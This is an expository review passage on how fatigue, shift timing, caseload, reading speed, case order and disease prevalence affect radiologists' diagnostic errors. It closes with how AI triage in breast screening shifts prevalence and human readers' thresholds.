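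In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) analysed 2,922,377 examinations that radiologists had read remotely. They linked each discrepancy to the shift and schedule of the radiologist who wrote the report. The errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours, according to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025).

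Those two figures are easy to misread because the timing of errors depends partly on when radiologists do most of their reading, and only those on long shifts reach an eleventh hour. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report a more useful result from the same study, that major discrepancies were more common on longer shifts and on those with a higher volume of work. The effects of length and volume are hard to separate because a radiologist who works longer usually reads more.

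A later study by Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, which Aquino and colleagues summarise, found only small differences between shifts. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, the major discrepancy rate was 0.13% on day shifts and 0.14% on overnight shifts. For MRI and CT angiography, which shows the blood vessels, it was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. Both differences between day and night were statistically significant, but in a very large set of records even differences too small to matter can be.

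| Records | Comparison | Major discrepancies | Relative change | Extra per 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruutiainen, residents | Earlier in the shift vs last two hours | 1% vs 2% | +100% | 100 |
| Zhou, X-ray, ultrasound and CT | Day vs overnight | 0.13% vs 0.14% | +8% | 1 |
| Zhou, MRI and CT angiography | Day vs overnight | 0.15% vs 0.23% | +53% | 8 |

The large relative increase for MRI and CT angiography amounts to only one additional major discrepancy in every 1,250 examinations. Ruutiainen's residents had a higher starting rate and a larger increase, but they were still in training, and all their reports received a final reading. Discrepancies in reports that are already final, like those in Zhou's data, are found only if somebody looks again, so the true number of additional errors there is probably greater than 1 or 8 per 10,000. If colleagues notice the same share of errors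 from day and night shifts, the relative changes would still be about right.

Patel and colleagues (2020) also compared day and night work, using body CT scans that radiologists in the United States read outside normal hours. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Patel's group found more errors during overnight assignments than daytime ones, especially later in the night. Its figures imply that the radiologists read only about two scans an hour, so volume is unlikely to explain the errors.

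### Why a night shift can look worse without fatigue

Patients scanned at night are more often emergency cases, and their scans may be harder to read. Zhou's group analysed each type of scan separately, but this removes only part of the difference, because a CT scan of a car crash patient is still harder to read than a routine follow-up CT.

Different people may also read the scans at night. In two surveys that Aquino and colleagues cite, 38 to 43% of institutions relied on trainees alone to read children's scans for at least part of the time outside normal hours. Fully trained radiologists may also be working outside their own field at night. When specialists in children's imaging reviewed reports by radiologists without that training, the rate of major discrepancies was as high as 21.7% in one study. A hospital with this kind of cover could record more errors at night even if no one was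 tired.

Comparisons within a shift are less vulnerable to these problems because the same resident writes the earlier and later reports. The patients still change through the night, but Aquino and colleagues cite a study in which residents' reports worsened with longer hours and improved after breaks. A break does not change which patients come in, so this is better evidence for fatigue than a difference between day and night reports. The study of overnight bone X-rays also avoids the problem of changing patients, since the images were chosen in advance.

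### Fewer errors at night

Several groups have found no increase in errors at night. The Finnish X-ray review by Huhtanen and colleagues, for example, showed no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts. Hanna and colleagues note that Bruni's group saw more major discrepancies in the final four hours of residents' night shifts, but that other investigators could not reproduce this.

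Some studies have found the opposite pattern. Aquino and colleagues describe a study of pediatric radiologists in which Sammer and colleagues counted "learning opportunities", cases that the radiologists' peers submitted for discussion because something could have gone better. The rate was highest for reports dictated between 5 pm and 10 pm and lowest between 10 pm and 7 am, even though the night radiologists handled the highest average volume. This may be because the people who work nights are those who cope well with them. In surveys of shift workers, people who are naturally more alert in the evening report adapting better to late hours. Sammer's group did not test this explanation, and peers may also submit fewer cases from the night shift.

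Wu and colleagues reported the most detailed contrary result, from a hospital in Shanghai. They randomly selected 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts from January 2023 to March 2024, during which 14 junior radiologists wrote 8,338 emergency reports. A senior radiologist reviewed every report before release. The researchers counted corrections that could affect treatment or lead to controversy, but not changes of wording.

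The seniors corrected 25.1% of the day reports and 21.9% of the night reports. The paper's closing summary describes the night rate as significantly lower, but by the paper's own analysis the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). A test that treated all 8,338 reports as independent would have given a p-value below 0.001, but it would have been wrong to use one because reports by the same radiologist tend to resemble one another. Daytime correction rates ranged from 13% to 61% across radiologists, so who was on duty mattered far more than whether it was day or night.

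Corrections also became less common in the second half of both kinds of shift:

| Part of the shift | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 8 am to 11 am | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day, 11 am to 4 pm | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night, 8 pm to 2 am | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night, 2 am to 8 am | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a lighter workload gave the night radiologists more time to think. This fits the quiet hours after 2 am, but in the first half of the night the pace was the same as in the morning and the correction rate was still six percentage points lower, so workload cannot be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also mention that interruptions are fewer at night, and that junior radiologists may improve during a shift as they get feedback from seniors.

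Rest rules may have helped the radiologists working nights. The hospital limits radiologists to 12 hours of work in a row and gives them 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Those on day shifts get no special rest, so the comparison is between rested radiologists working at night and radiologists in the middle of an ordinary working week. It does not show that night work is harmless. It also cannot show whether the rest helped, because every radiologist on nights had the same rest.

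A less reassuring explanation is that the senior radiologists, who checked the reports during their own shifts, grew tired and became less thorough as the hours passed. Fewer corrections would then mean that more errors got through. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They could have tested it by having rested radiologists re-read a sample of the reports without knowing when each was written. The same doubt applies to any discrepancy study in which the checker works the same hours as the reader.

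### Ability or threshold

Fatigue could make radiologists worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones, or it could only change how suspicious a finding must look before they report it. If tired radiologists are only more reluctant to report, reminding them to mention weaker suspicions could correct that, but a reminder cannot restore their ability to tell the images apart.

The experiments on fractures and lung nodules suggest a loss of detection ability, because accuracy fell on measures that do not depend on a single threshold. The evidence is clearest in the night-shift experiment, where misses rose from 56 to 72 and false alarms from 4 to 7. If only the readers' threshold had changed, one would have risen and the other fallen. The three additional false alarms could be chance, but the fall in AUC, which also uses the readers' confidence ratings, was statistically significant.

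The evidence from chest X-rays is more mixed. Krupinski reports in *Does fatigue have any impact on satisfaction of search?* that adding a nodule to an image hardly changed how well late-day readers could detect a different abnormality (AUC 0.667 with the nodule and 0.679 without it). The nodule did raise their threshold for reporting that abnormality, but fatigue did not seem to make this effect worse.

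*The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search* (2017) attributes a different pattern to fatigue itself, which reduced correct detections more than it reduced false alarms. This pattern could come from a loss of ability or from a stricter threshold. A reader who already raises few false alarms can't reduce them much further, so becoming stricter will mostly reduce correct detections. Comparing the size of the two drops can't distinguish these explanations without the full curve.

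The pattern is different in breast screening, where Bernstein and colleagues compared mammography and tomosynthesis readings by time of day and found a rise in false positives. The time-of-day analysis of the English screening trial likewise found slightly more recalls in the evening and no significant difference in cancer detection. If false alarms rose and readers found no more cancers, they had become less able to tell cancers from harmless findings. But cancer is so rare in screening that a small gain in detection could go unnoticed, so readers may only have lowered their threshold for recall.

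Discrepancy records from emergency and hospital work cannot resolve this, because they combine misses and false alarms in one total and so do not show whether each rose or fell. The evidence for a loss of ability therefore comes from small experiments with enriched test sets, and it is strongest for subtle fractures after a night without sleep.

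## Case volume, reading speed and position in the list

A radiologist can have too much to read even early in a shift. Reading 80 scans instead of 40 in an eight-hour shift cuts the average time per scan from 12 minutes to six. It is rarely possible to separate the effect of a heavy caseload from that of long hours in clinical records, including Hanna's 2.9 million examinations.

The size of a workload also depends on how researchers measure it. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) compared the on-call work at a large Dutch hospital every January from 2006 to 2020. The number of examinations more than doubled, from 1,253 to 2,740, but CT scans, which take much longer to read than X-rays, rose from 112 to 817. In relative value units, which weight each examination by its time, complexity and cost, the workload roughly quadrupled, while the number of radiology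 staff on call did not increase. Bruls and Kwee did not measure errors. Most researchers who have measured them simply counted cases, so a wrist X-ray counted as much as a whole-body CT.

### Errors on busy shifts

In *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023) studied CT and MRI readings by neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and spine. They compared 564 readings that contained an error with 1,019 that did not. They matched the two groups by radiologist and type of examination, so differences in skill between radiologists could not explain the results.

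The errors came from shifts averaging 50.0 examinations, compared with 45.4 for the correct readings. Errors became more likely as shift volume rose, with an odds ratio of 1.27 after adjustment for other factors. Weekend work had an odds ratio of 1.69. The difference in volume is small compared with the variation between shifts (a standard deviation of about 22 examinations), so many of the errors must have happened on fairly light shifts.

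Unexpectedly, the radiologists also spent longer on the examinations they got wrong, an average of 16.3 minutes versus 14.8. This difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for volume and the other factors (odds ratio 1.18). It does not show that reading slowly causes errors, because a scan with subtle or conflicting findings takes longer to read and is easier to get wrong, and even two examinations of the same type, such as brain MRIs, can differ greatly in difficulty. Ivanovic and colleagues also measured reading time as the minutes since the radiologist finished the previous report, so it includes interruptions such as phone calls and questions from colleagues, which could both lengthen the reading and cause the error.

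A second study by Ivanovic's group, published in 2024, calculated error rates at different shift volumes, according to Radiology Business. The neuroradiologists made 643 errors between 2014 and 2020, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations. The rate was 1.59 per 1,000 on shifts of up to 26 examinations and 2.58 on busier ones, with the steepest rise at 67 to 90. These rates imply that about 22% of examinations came from the lighter shifts. If all shifts had had the lower rate, there would have been about 430 errors. A cap on volume could achieve that only if volume caused the whole difference, but lighter shifts may also have had easier cases or fewer interruptions.

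The figure of 26 is less exact than it looks, because Ivanovic's group chose the cut-offs using the same data they used to calculate the error rates. When researchers pick the dividing line that gives the clearest contrast, chance affects where it falls, so another hospital's records would probably give a different line and a smaller contrast. The 27th examination is also probably hardly more dangerous than the 26th, although a cut-off suggests a sudden jump in risk. The 2024 study is not independent confirmation of the earlier one, since both cover neuroradiology in the same years and probably share many of the same errors.

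Kasalak and colleagues (2023), in *Work overload and diagnostic errors in radiology*, examined 49 errors in CT reports and compared the radiologist's workload on the day of each error with their usual workload. The radiologists were typically busier than usual on those days. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make an error. Suppose a radiologist alternates between days of 50 and 150 scans and makes errors on the same share of scans on both. Three-quarters of the errors will fall on the busy days, so the workload on the day of an error will average 125 scans, compared with the usual 100. Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by comparing examinations instead of days, since a busy day includes more correct readings as well as more errors.

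In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, Brown, Burck and Neep (2024) studied radiographers in an Australian emergency department who give a first opinion on the X-rays they take. Accuracy did not fall significantly as the hourly number of examinations rose (p = 0.136). However, this measure of workload was crude because it did not account for the number of radiographers on duty, which rose from one at night to three in the evening. They also checked only 48 opinions for each hour of the day.

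### Reading at twice the speed

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, had five radiologists report CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists missed major findings in 10% of cases at normal speed and 26.6% at the faster speed. With only five readers, the size of the increase is very uncertain, but the result suggests that haste can cause misses even when nobody is tired. Ordinary time pressure in a hospital may do less harm, because a radiologist who is behind schedule can still slow down for a difficult scan.

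Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied both reading speed and scan order in 5,191 CT scans of the bowel that seven radiologists had searched for polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) at two British hospitals. Endoscopy or surgery confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first bowel scan of the day, but in 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later.

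That is a fall of nearly 40%, but it probably overstates the effect of sequence. The figure for the fifth scan comes only from days with at least five bowel scans, so radiologists who read long lists have more influence on it. One radiologist read 2,056 of the scans and had one of the lowest detection rates. In Obaro and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between radiologists, the odds of a confirmed polyp fell by 7% with each successive scan, or about 25% from the first scan to the fifth. The radiologists may also have read some urgent cases first, although both hospitals normally reported scans in date order.

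Radiologists who took longer over normal scans found more polyps, but the link was weak. Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase in detection. Reading speed cannot fully explain why detection declined later in the list. At one hospital, the average time per scan fell from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 for the fifth and later ones. At the other it did not fall, yet Obaro and colleagues describe the decline in detection as consistent across both.

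### Accuracy over a single session

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person continues a monotonous search. Researchers first noticed it during the Second World War, when British radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then reproduced it in the laboratory by having observers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps.

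Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for the same pattern in data from six earlier experiments with enriched test sets. The table shows the estimated change from the beginning to the end of a session, in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Test set | Cases per session | Sensitivity | Specificity |
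|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, lung nodules | 100 | −41* | +3 |
| Chest X-ray, lung nodules | 100 | −8* | +5 |
| Bone X-ray, fractures | 60 | −1 | +27* |
| Mammograms (two studies combined) | 50 | −7 | +7 |
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* |

The chest CT readings come from Krupinski's experiment on long workdays, in which the residents' accuracy fell by only four points between the start and end of the day. A drop of 41 points within one session is therefore surprisingly large. The scans scrolled at a fixed speed, so a reader whose attention lapsed could not go back. Most of the experiments also used only a few case orders. If the harder cases happened to come late, sensitivity would have fallen even if the readers had stayed alert.

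### Reversing the order for one reader

The English screening trial CO-OPS (Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in Screening) tested whether a vigilance decrement causes missed cancers in ordinary practice. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. At 46 screening centres, 360 qualified readers examined mammograms from 1,194,147 women in batches.

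In English breast screening, two readers normally go through each batch of mammograms in the same order. If both become less vigilant during a batch, the last women on the list get two less attentive readings. In the CO-OPS trial, software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, the mammograms one reader saw last were the ones the other saw first. If vigilance fell over the batch, pairs reading in opposite orders should have found more cancers than pairs reading in the same order.

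The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97–1.06). Their rates of recall and disagreement were also almost the same.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had hoped to detect an extra 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 fewer to 0.4 more, so the trial rules out a benefit that large, though not a smaller one. They also analysed the first reader's results by position in the batch. After adjusting for the women's age and screening history, they found that the odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case as for the first (odds ratio 0.995, 95% confidence interval 0.938–1.055). This is stronger evidence against a vigilance decrement than the comparison between the two orders, which depends on how well one reader makes up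 for the other's misses.

Two features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. The second reader could look up the first reader's decision at 30 of the 46 centres, although reversing the order made no difference at the other 16 either. Readers in the opposite-order group also did not follow the plan for 13% of the women, which would have slightly diluted any effect.

The result does not show that tired radiologists read as well as rested ones. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and nobody recorded how long the readers had been at work, what breaks they had taken or how tired they felt. Reversing the order made no difference in batches read later in the day, but the readers may not have been working long by then. They were also looking for only one kind of disease, with no emergencies to interrupt them, so the trial is weak evidence about reading trauma CT overnight.

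Individual readers' recall rate fell within a batch, from 6.4% of women at the first position to 4.6% at the 40th. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already seen signs of this at one centre, where seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Cancer detection stayed level in the trial, so the fall in recall there was mostly due to fewer false alarms.

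The evening rise in recalls, found in a later analysis of part of the CO-OPS data, was small. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that women whose mammograms were read between 5 pm and 1 am were 1.07 times as likely to be recalled as those whose mammograms were read at other times, or about three extra recalls per 1,000 women. The rise remained after the researchers excluded readers who never worked evenings, so it was not simply because different people worked then. Recalls fell within a batch but rose in the evening, which is a reason to treat time on task and time of day separately.

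### Up to 200 mammograms without a break

Many readers in CO-OPS read several batches in a row. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the time of each decision to reconstruct these sessions, counting any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break. They also included cancers that appeared in the three years after screening, so they could estimate sensitivity as well as the detection rate.

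Between the start of a session and the 200th case, the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds and the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Neither sensitivity nor the cancer detection rate changed significantly. The recall rate also fell when readers went through the same batches in reverse order, so the fall was not caused by women with suspicious mammograms coming first.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that there was no vigilance decrement, but their results are also consistent with a modest one. The odds ratio for cancer detection was 0.998 for every five additional cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to roughly 8% lower odds of detection, with an interval from about 21% lower to 3% higher.

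*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and did find a small decline. Estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth case after a break to 85.9% at the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Per 1,000 readings, there were about 0.3 fewer cancers found and 11 fewer false alarms. The number of cancers found fell by about 10% between the tenth and the 200th case, which is close to the English estimate, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

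The Norwegian decline may not be entirely due to the readers. Radiologists found almost twice as many cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions as after the 66th, probably because staff had told them about suspicious cases and they read those first. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their model, but obvious cancers may still have been more common early in the list. They also counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader caught it, so the sensitivity figures exclude cancers that both readers missed.

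Readers seem to need stronger evidence to recall a woman as a session goes on, which would explain most of the results in both countries. This higher threshold prevents many false alarms and, if the threshold was low to begin with, causes readers to miss few additional cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that cancer detection fell more among the Norwegian readers because they started from a different threshold and read faster. A radiologist looking for brain haemorrhages may not be able to raise the threshold safely, since doing so could mean missing real haemorrhages.

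The results probably differ from those with the enriched test sets for several reasons. Laboratory sessions often control the pace, while screening readers can look at a mammogram for as long as they need. A tumour stays on the screen, unlike a radar signal, which vanishes. Readers may also try harder when a real patient could be harmed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that in a study of airport security, staff who could search bags for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as staff limited to 20 minutes.

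### Volume caps, breaks and schedules

Researchers have proposed several remedies, but only changing the order of cases has been tested in a large randomised trial, and it did not work. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton wrote in 2019 that nobody had robustly tested four others in real reading rooms: break schedules, protection from interruptions, caffeine, and moving the most critical work to the start of a shift.

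Ivanovic's group recommends limiting neuroradiologists to between 19 and 26 examinations a shift. The evidence supports a link between volume and error, but nobody has introduced such a limit and measured its effect. The neuroradiologist Ben White told Radiology Business that about 20 cases is well below what even the slowest departments expect, and that somebody still has to read the rest. Ivanovic replied that institutions such as the Mayo Clinic combine low volumes with a healthy profit. A cap could also delay care. On a shift with 45 examinations, a cap of 26 leaves 19 for another radiologist, and if there isn't one, those patients wait. Obaro and colleagues consider an unread scan worse than one read under pressure.

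For CT scans of the bowel, Obaro and colleagues propose at least 20 minutes per scan and no more than four scans in a row without a break. They suggest a four-hour session of eight scans with a half-hour break in the middle, which allows about 26 minutes per scan. They based the 20-minute minimum on the average time for the first scan of the day at the faster hospital, and did not test whether it prevents misses. A minimum time could fail to prevent misses if radiologists keep scans open longer without searching more carefully.

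Studies of breast screening give little support for compulsory breaks. European guidelines from 2006 indicated that readers' performance deteriorates after 30 to 40 minutes, but Backmann and colleagues note that this advice rested mainly on expert opinion. In the English data, readers recalled women at a higher rate after a break, and at a still higher rate at the start of the day, without clearly finding more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers choose their own breaks and read up to 200 cases without interruption. This recommendation rests on observational data, and the readers who kept going may have been those who still felt alert. It may not suit overnight emergency work, where residents in Ruutiainen's study had more major discrepancies in the last two hours of long shifts.

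A trial of volume caps would be practical. A hospital could randomly assign shifts to a cap or to normal volume, then have radiologists who don't know which shifts were capped re-read a sample of examinations from both groups. It would also need to count the patients whose scans waited longer because of the cap. Detecting a difference as large as that between 1.59 and 2.58 errors per 1,000 examinations would take roughly 33,000 examinations in each group at the usual 80% power, and somewhat more because readings by the same radiologist resemble one another. Ivanovic's group had records of about 270,000 examinations.

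## Why rare findings are missed more often

The readers in the English screening trial found cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, so even an alert reader spent nearly the whole session looking at normal breasts. This rarity can itself cause misses. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Wolfe and his colleagues had non-experts look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The searchers missed significantly more of the tools and raised fewer false alarms when 2% of the pictures contained a tool than when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes another laboratory search, in which the hit rate fell from 58% to 40% when prevalence dropped from 50% to 10%.

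According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to call something a target and give up sooner when they find nothing. In Kundel and Nodine's terms, the first change should produce decision errors and the second should produce search errors.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether expert radiologists show the effect in their real work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to an urban hospital's routine screening work under invented names. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The insertions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

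Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Ordinary screening (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic readers missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The clinic miss rate is imprecise because it comes from one reading of each of 50 cancers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%.

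The two phases differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory did not bring a healthy woman back for tests, so the readers had less reason to avoid one. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the problem but see no way around it. Radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening mammograms showed cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would be impractically long. They argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder for real patients. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) supports this argument, since the radiologists in that study read the same mammograms better in the clinic than in the laboratory.

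A stricter threshold may explain only part of the gap. In the standard model of detection, readers' suspicion follows one bell curve for normal cases and another for abnormal ones. Under this model, the clinic readers could have cut their misses to 12% by lowering their threshold, but they would then have flagged about 42% of the normal mammograms. The laboratory readers flagged only 27%. They therefore also seem to have been better at distinguishing abnormal cases from normal ones, perhaps because they searched for longer. With only 50 normal cases, however, the difference could be due to chance.

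### Why the AUC can stay the same

Five years before their comparison of clinic and laboratory, Gur's group published an experiment that seems to contradict Evans and colleagues. Fourteen readers looked for lung nodules, collapsed lungs and interstitial disease (disorders that inflame or scar the lung tissue) at five levels of prevalence, which ranged from 21% down to 2% for nodules. The AUC did not change significantly with prevalence.

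Both results can be true because a stricter threshold causes more misses without changing the AUC. For example, under the standard model, a reader with an AUC of 0.90 could miss 12% of abnormal cases and flag 26% of normal ones. With a stricter threshold, the same reader would miss 30% and flag 10%.

This reconciliation is incomplete. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, a reanalysis of the data from Gur's experiment, reports that readers unexpectedly gave higher suspicion ratings when disease was rarer. As the prevalence of nodules fell from 21% to 2%, the average rating rose from 52.6 to 57.6 for cases with a nodule and from 15.4 to 20.1 for cases without one. Evans and colleagues' radiologists, by contrast, had apparently become less willing to flag an image when cancer was rare. However, rating an image is different from deciding whether to recall a patient, and readers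 may judge each image against the others in the list, so a faint shadow may stand out more when the list has few nodules.

Other researchers have changed readers' expectations while keeping the images the same. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays but led three groups to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. Accuracy did not change, but radiologists who expected more abnormalities made more eye fixations and examined the images for longer. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that suggested more or less disease, and those with higher expectations over-reported abnormalities. Expectations can therefore affect radiologists before they have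 read any images on the list.

The largest body of evidence suggests that people miss rare targets more often because they set a stricter threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including some with medical images. It compared conditions in which 1 to 30% of trials contained a target with conditions in which 40 to 60% did. At low prevalence, the threshold was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but the ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably (0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

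The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of answering "no". In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues studied people looking for immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. They found that rarity made both experts and novices less willing to report these cells when they had feedback, but that neither group's threshold moved significantly without it.

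In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start counting doubtful items as targets when real ones become rare. If Gur's readers had no feedback, as is usual in such experiments, the same tendency could explain why their ratings rose. Experience may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare, although the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

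### The best threshold for a rare disease

A stricter threshold for a rarer disease is not necessarily a mistake. Signal detection theory, the mathematics behind the AUC, gives a rule for the threshold that does the least total harm. The reader should flag an image when its likelihood ratio is greater than:

**(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)**

Here p is the prevalence, so (1 − p)/p is the number of normal cases for each abnormal one. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the image. A ratio of 10 means abnormal cases are ten times as likely as normal ones to produce an image like this one. The two costs are the harm each error does compared with a correct decision. In breast screening, a false alarm causes needless tests and worry, while a miss delays treatment.

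The rule follows from comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds that the case is abnormal are p/(1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the image's likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Flagging the case is better when the new odds, multiplied by the harm of a miss, exceed the harm of a false alarm. Rearranging this condition gives the formula.

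If half the cases are abnormal and a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall do equal harm, the required likelihood ratio is 1, so the reader should flag any image that looks more like disease than not. If the harms are still equal but prevalence is 0.6%, the ratio would have to exceed 166. Because a missed cancer actually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall, screening programmes accept weaker evidence than this.

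Evans and colleagues call the human response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most of life but doubt that it suits cancer screening. In the formula, the right threshold depends on the values given to missed cancers and needless recalls. Without those values, nobody can say whether a reader who misses 30% of cancers has set the threshold too high or struck a reasonable balance between the two errors. Stopping the search early is harder to defend, unless the time saved helps other patients.

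*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that experimenters can move people's thresholds by changing rewards and penalties or by telling them to be stricter or more lenient. A department might likewise ask its readers to report weaker suspicions.

### What sorting by AI does to prevalence

AI that sorts examinations changes p for whoever reads them next. In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The AI flags 1,000 examinations, which include 54 of the cancers, and clears the other 9,000. The last column of the table assumes that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, a figure chosen only for illustration.

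| List | Examinations | Cancers | Prevalence | Normal cases per cancer | Likelihood ratio required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% | 166 | 1.7 |
| Flagged by the AI | 1,000 | 54 | 5.4% | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| Cleared by the AI | 9,000 | 6 | about 0.07% | 1,499 | 15 |

Cancers are about nine times rarer among the cleared examinations than before, so a reviewer who reads 200 examinations a session would meet one about once in seven or eight sessions. Under the formula, with these penalties for errors, the reviewer should require nine times as much evidence before flagging an image. A hospital that adds this review as a safeguard may therefore get a reader who reasonably flags almost nothing.

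The AI's flag already provides much of the evidence for recalling a woman, so the required ratio on the flagged list is below 1. The reader should therefore recall her even if her mammogram looks somewhat more normal than abnormal.

This calculation treats the reader's evidence as independent of the AI's, but both come from the same image. The six cancers the AI cleared may also be harder than average for a person to detect, so a reviewer could miss more of them even with an unchanged threshold.

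### A cancer-rich list, with and without AI

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined both cancer prevalence and AI advice. The study used screening mammograms from 758 women at a Swedish hospital, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three breast radiologists assessed the mammograms by double reading and discussed any case that either reader flagged. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with the AI's score and its marks on the image. They were not told how many of the women had cancer.

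| | Original screening | Study readers without AI | Study readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the list and lowered their threshold without meaning to. The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers varied the AI advice, not the prevalence, and the original screening decisions came from other radiologists working years earlier. Those radiologists also knew about any symptoms the women had reported and any earlier biopsies. The study readers did not, and they had no previous mammograms, which can show that a suspicious-looking spot has not changed for years. This missing information probably explains some of the fall in specificity.

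Compared with the original screening, the study readers without AI found 75 more cancers and raised 118 more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off when half the women have cancer. With the same changes in sensitivity and specificity, readers screening the 10,000 women in the invented example would find about 12 more cancers and raise about 3,100 more false alarms.

With the AI's advice, the readers moved back towards a stricter threshold. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the software to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the readers' sensitivity and specificity both moved closer to the software's. The readers found 16 cancers they had previously missed and missed 39 they had previously found, while their false alarms fell by 71. When individual readers changed their minds, they almost always withdrew a suspicion (168 of 174 changes), and 57 of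 those 168 women had cancer. Nearly all these changes involved findings that the reader had rated as only mildly suspicious.

A software threshold suited to ordinary screening is too strict for a list in which half the women have cancer, and this mismatch partly explains the lost detections. A hospital could create a milder mismatch of this kind by sending high-risk examinations to a separate list and showing readers software advice calibrated for the whole population.

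### What nobody has measured on cleared scans

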